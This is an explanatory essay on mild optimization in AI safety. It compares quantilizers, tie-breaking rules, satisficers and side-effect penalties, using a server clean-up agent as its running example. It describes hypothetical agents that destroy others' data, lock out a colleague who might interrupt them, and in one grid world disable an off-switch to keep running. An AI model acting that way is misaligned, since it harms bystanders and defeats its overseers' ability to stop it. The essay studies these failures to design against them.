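Let p be the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution succeeds, which is 0.4 on the server. Suppose that q is no larger than p, so the top fraction contains only successful plans. In a definition that Taylor gave in 2015, plans that tie at the cut share the available probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Here all the successful plans tie, so each one gets

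Q(a) = p(a)/p.

Regardless of q, the agent chooses each successful plan as often as the administrators do when they succeed. It is 1/p times as likely as they are to choose any given successful plan, where p is their probability of success, and it never chooses an unsuccessful one. By the same proof as before, its expected hidden cost is therefore at most C/p. On the server, that bound is 0.0001/0.4 = 0.00025, whether the operator sets q to 0.4 or to 0.01. At q = 0.01, the general bound of C/q is 0.01, which is 40 times as high.

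The cost reaches C/p only if every destructive plan frees the space. Selecting for success multiplies the rate of destruction by the success rate of destructive plans divided by p. If destructive plans succeeded 40% of the time, like plans in general, the agent would destroy data as often as the administrators do. If they succeeded 80% of the time, it would destroy data twice as often.

The agent can follow this rule by drawing plans from the base distribution until it finds one that it predicts will work, then carrying out only that plan. This takes 2.5 draws on average and doesn't require working out a top fraction.

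### Ordering ties arbitrarily

Carey lets the designer put tied actions in any order, a rule he attributes in a footnote to Taylor's 2016 paper. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer then keeps only 100 of the 4,000 successful plans. If the destructive plan is one of them, the agent picks it once in every 100 runs on average. The table compares the two rules when the destructive plan frees the space.

| Quantile fraction q | Chance of success | Expected hidden cost, ties shared in proportion | Highest expected hidden cost, ties in any order |
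|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00025 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.00025 | 1 |

Both columns satisfy the cost bound. But under the second rule, lowering q below 0.4 doesn't increase success and may greatly increase harm. The original problem recurs within the top fraction, because neither the goal nor the administrators' habits determine which successful plans the agent keeps.

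The choice between plans with equal scores may depend on something as mundane as the order in which they were listed. Many sorting programs keep items with equal scores in their original order. If the agent lists its plans from quickest to slowest, deleting one large file comes before compressing hundreds of small ones.

Shuffling the tied plans helps, but the agent has to do it before every run. If it shuffles once and reuses that order for every request, there is a 2.5% chance that the destructive plan is among the 100 it keeps, in which case it destroys the data in 1% of its runs. Otherwise it never does. The average probability of destruction per run, over all possible shuffles, is 0.00025, but an operator with a bad shuffle still faces the 1% rate. A fresh shuffle each time gives every successful plan the same chance of being chosen, which matches the proportional rule because these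 plans are equally likely under the base distribution. When they aren't, giving each tied plan an equal chance brings back the problem of relabelled plans, where 900 near-copies of one plan have 900 times the combined chance of a plan that appears once.

### Near ties

Exact ties are rare once the agent has to estimate its chances of success. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of an AI that only has to paint one car pink. A maximizer will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it very slightly more certain that one car is pink.

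A quantilizer has little difficulty with this example, since people almost never choose such a plan. Small differences between ordinary plans cause more trouble. Suppose the agent estimates that the destructive plan will free enough space with probability 0.99, and each of the other 3,999 good plans with probability 0.98. The destructive plan now ranks first, so at q = 0.01 the agent keeps it under any tie rule and picks it in 1% of runs. This raises the expected success rate from about 0.98 to 0.9801. The operator gets one more success in 10,000 runs, along with 40 times as much destruction.

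The designer can prevent this by having the agent treat all plans above some threshold, such as an estimated success rate of 0.95, as equally good. The agent then picks among them at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution, and the C/p limit applies again, with p now the share of base plans that pass the threshold. Setting q equal to p has the same effect. Unlike C, p is easy to estimate when it is fairly large. With a sample of 100 base plans, the designer can estimate p to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

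### Goals that people seldom reach

If p is smaller than q, the quantilizer keeps all the successful plans and fills the rest of its top fraction with failures, so it succeeds in only p/q of its runs. To succeed every time, it needs a q no larger than p. The cost bound is then at least C/p, which grows as success becomes rarer. The table holds the base cost at 0.0001.

| Base success rate p | Chance of success at q = 0.01 | Largest q that always succeeds | Limit C/p |
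|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.00025 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0001 | 1 |

An agent that always succeeds cannot guarantee a worst-case cost below C/p without further knowledge of where the harm lies. It must put a total probability of 1 on plans whose base probabilities add up to only p, so it must make at least one plan 1/p or more times as likely as the base distribution does. The agent's worst-case cost is C times the largest such ratio, and is therefore at least C/p. Sampling the successful plans in proportion to their base probabilities achieves this bound.

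The tie rule also matters for plans that fail. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, nine runs in ten end in a plan that doesn't work. If the rule divides this probability among the failing plans in proportion to how often the administrators choose them, the agent picks each one about 0.9 times as often as the administrators do, so it adds no harm through these plans. An arbitrary order could instead concentrate those runs on the most harmful failing plans. A designer would do better to have the agent report that it can't find a working plan, provided the report itself does no harm.

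A goal can be bounded and still be very hard. Finding one cure for a disease is as limited a goal as painting one car, but a plan drawn from what people ordinarily do almost never achieves it. *Mild optimization* raises a similar objection about the long run. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the way things stand, a quantilizer would probably fall short of them. (The page describes a slightly different quantilizer, which selects among outcomes relative to a null action.)

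### Compared with a satisficer

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts all 4,000 successful plans, and its definition doesn't determine which one it takes. It could take the destructive plan every time, for an expected cost of 1, or it could take a plan that no administrator would think of. The trouble with the rule, according to *Mild optimization*, is that "it doesn't exclude extremely optimized solutions". A plan with a success probability of 0.99999999 also passes a threshold of 0.95, however much damage it does.

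A satisficer that draws plans from the base distribution until one passes has exactly the quantilizer's limit of C/p, so the threshold isn't really at fault. On a bounded goal, a quantilizer that breaks ties proportionally is a satisficer with a trusted way of choosing among acceptable plans. Choosing at random isn't enough by itself. The soft-max agent in Everitt and colleagues' example chose at random and did badly because most of its options were bad.

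The tie-breaker also affects how the agent thinks. *Mild optimization* points out that many steps in a search could as easily pick the highest-ranking option as a random high-ranking one. Either produces an acceptable plan, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer the random version. It may therefore turn into a maximizer step by step, without building a separate one. A quantilizer's specification requires the random draw, and replacing it with a maximizing step would usually break the cap.

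### Whose care protects the measurements

A quantilizer on the server is still indifferent to the colleague's measurements. If the base distribution gave equal probability to two successful plans, one harmless and one ruinous, the agent would be equally likely to take either. The measurements are fairly safe only because administrators seldom delete other people's only copies, and the agent chooses among successful plans according to how likely administrators are to use them.

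The bound is a good answer to the worry for those who hold that no stronger guarantee is possible. The designer wanted an agent that succeeds without knowing what else matters, and C/p is the lowest limit that such an agent can guarantee. Critics can accept this account and still find their complaint confirmed, since all the agent's care comes from the administrators. On an easy task the complaint is true but matters little to the operator, because an agent that at worst causes accidents 2.5 times as often as the administrators do is good enough for many offices.

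However, selecting for success can weaken or remove the careful habits the agent copies from the administrators. Suppose 75% of the administrators' plans are careful and include a check on who owns each file, and 20% of these careful plans free the space. The other 25% are careless and always free it. The overall success rate is then 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4, as before, but careless plans make up 62.5% of the successes. Now suppose the request is for 200 GB, which no careful plan achieves and a tenth of the careless ones do. The success rate falls to 0.025, and the agent is careless in every run because only careless plans succeed. If all the destructive plans are among those that succeed, the agent destroys data in 1 run in 250, compared with 1 in 4,000 for the easier request.

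A limited goal can also bring an agent into conflict with the people around it. If a colleague might interrupt the clean-up, locking that colleague out makes success a little more likely. A quantilizer will rarely do this if administrators rarely do, but if only administrators who lock others out succeed at a task, it has no other plans to choose from.

### Penalizing lost options

The alternative is to give the agent a reason to avoid side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observe that quantilization helps to prevent side effects but provides no way to quantify them. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step. The penalty is a measure of how far the current state is from a baseline state, multiplied by a weight β.

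Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has closed off. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is the current state and b the baseline, the penalty is the average over all states s of

max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

The penalty increases when states become harder to reach but does not decrease when states become easier to reach. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

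The baseline needs as much care as the measure. If it is the starting state, the agent interferes with other people, as Amodei and colleagues warned. In one simulated test, agents with this baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to a hungry customer. If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by following the two cases forward in time to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability led to nearly ideal behaviour in all three of their main test environments.

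The measure works on the server if the agent can restore old logs from an archive but can't restore the measurements. It works badly if both deletions are permanent. Suppose the disk holds ten files, so there are 1,024 possible combinations of surviving files. Deleting the measurements file makes half of these combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting three old logs makes seven-eighths of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875, so the agent has a reason to delete the measurements instead.

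Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but someone then has to know which files matter. They also acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grid worlds, since it compares every pair of states. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

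### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do at each of them. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best total reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from its ordinary reward.

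Suppose the auxiliary goals on the server are to analyse the measurements and to run a set of software tests, and the agent could earn 10 on each. If it deletes the measurements, it can earn nothing on the first goal, so the scaled penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the score for deleting the measurements drops from 0.99 to about 0.66, while deleting the logs still scores 0.98. The agent would go back to deleting the measurements only if the designer set λ below 0.02. But if neither auxiliary goal involved the measurements, the penalty would be zero and the agent would delete them.

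Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals don't need to resemble the true goal. They used 30 randomly generated reward functions in five small grid worlds, and even five of these functions were enough to discourage side effects. Their planning agent got the best possible outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. In a grid world, a random reward depends on every detail of the state, so a set of these rewards can't easily miss a detail. They speculate that a small sample of goals somewhat related to the task would be enough in larger environments that the agent sees only in part.

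The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. One of the grid worlds shuts the agent down unless it disables an off-switch. A version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, because staying on increases what the agent can do later. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains may also keep the agent from making desirable changes. On the server, free space makes many other goals easier, so an agent may incur a penalty for doing its job. This penalty is much the same for every successful plan, so it doesn't distort the choice among them, but a large λ could make the agent do nothing.

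The weight λ therefore needs to be set as carefully as q. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds for a finite number of observations. This method requires somebody to recognise undesirable outcomes as they happen. The quantilizer's cost bound doesn't require this during operation, but an operator has to judge beforehand which outcomes are undesirable in order to estimate C.

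### Combining a penalty with quantilizing

*Mild optimization* treats low impact and mild optimization as complementary. An agent that minimizes its measured impact will find any subtle flaw in the measure, while an agent that optimizes mildly is less likely to. In the ten-file example, suppose the flawed penalty is lower for the destructive plan than for any other successful plan. An agent that minimizes the penalty then takes the destructive plan every time, while a quantilizer that uses the penalty to rank successful plans takes it in 1% of runs at q = 0.01.

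The cost bound holds for any such combination because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent scores its plans. But ranking by the penalty breaks the ties, so the limit on the server loosens from C/p back to C/q. A designer can keep most of the tighter limit by using the penalty as a filter. Suppose 60% of successful plans have an acceptably low penalty, and the agent samples from these in proportion to their base probabilities. They make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the base distribution, so the rate of destructive plans is at most 0.0001/0.24, or about 0.0004, even if the filter catches none of them. If it catches 90% of them, the worst-case rate falls to about 0.00004, less than half the administrators' own. The filter lowers the rate if it rejects more than 40% of the destructive plans, since it rejects 40% of successful plans overall.

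The operator could also build the base distribution from the penalty, giving each action a weight that shrinks as its measured impact grows. This doesn't require a model of people, but it loses the evidence of their behaviour, so the operator has to estimate C for a distribution that nobody has used before.

### Protecting one domain

Taylor's targeted-impact variant requires the agent to be low-impact only within a chosen domain. According to MIRI, it may let a designer get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost.

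One simple way to do this is to cap the probability of each effect on the domain instead of the probability of each plan. If the domain is other people's files, the agent groups plans by what they do to those files, and may make no group more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Within a group, it can freely choose the best plan. The original proof then applies to groups, so the expected harm that depends only on those files is at most C/q, where C now covers only that kind of harm.

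If 90% of the administrators' plans leave other people's files alone, an agent with q = 0.9 can choose from that group every time. It can take the best plan in the group even if people would come up with it only once in a million attempts. An ordinary quantilizer that always took that plan would need a q of one in a million. The limit of C/p no longer applies to the whole task, because the agent has given up protection outside the domain.

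The designer gives up two protections in exchange. First, nothing limits how often the agent picks a harmful plan from the permitted group, such as one that leaves every file intact but slows everyone's programs to a halt. Second, the agent must predict correctly which group a plan belongs to. An ordinary quantilizer's bound covers harm from mistaken predictions, but here the agent can run a plan every time if it wrongly expects the plan to leave other people's files alone.
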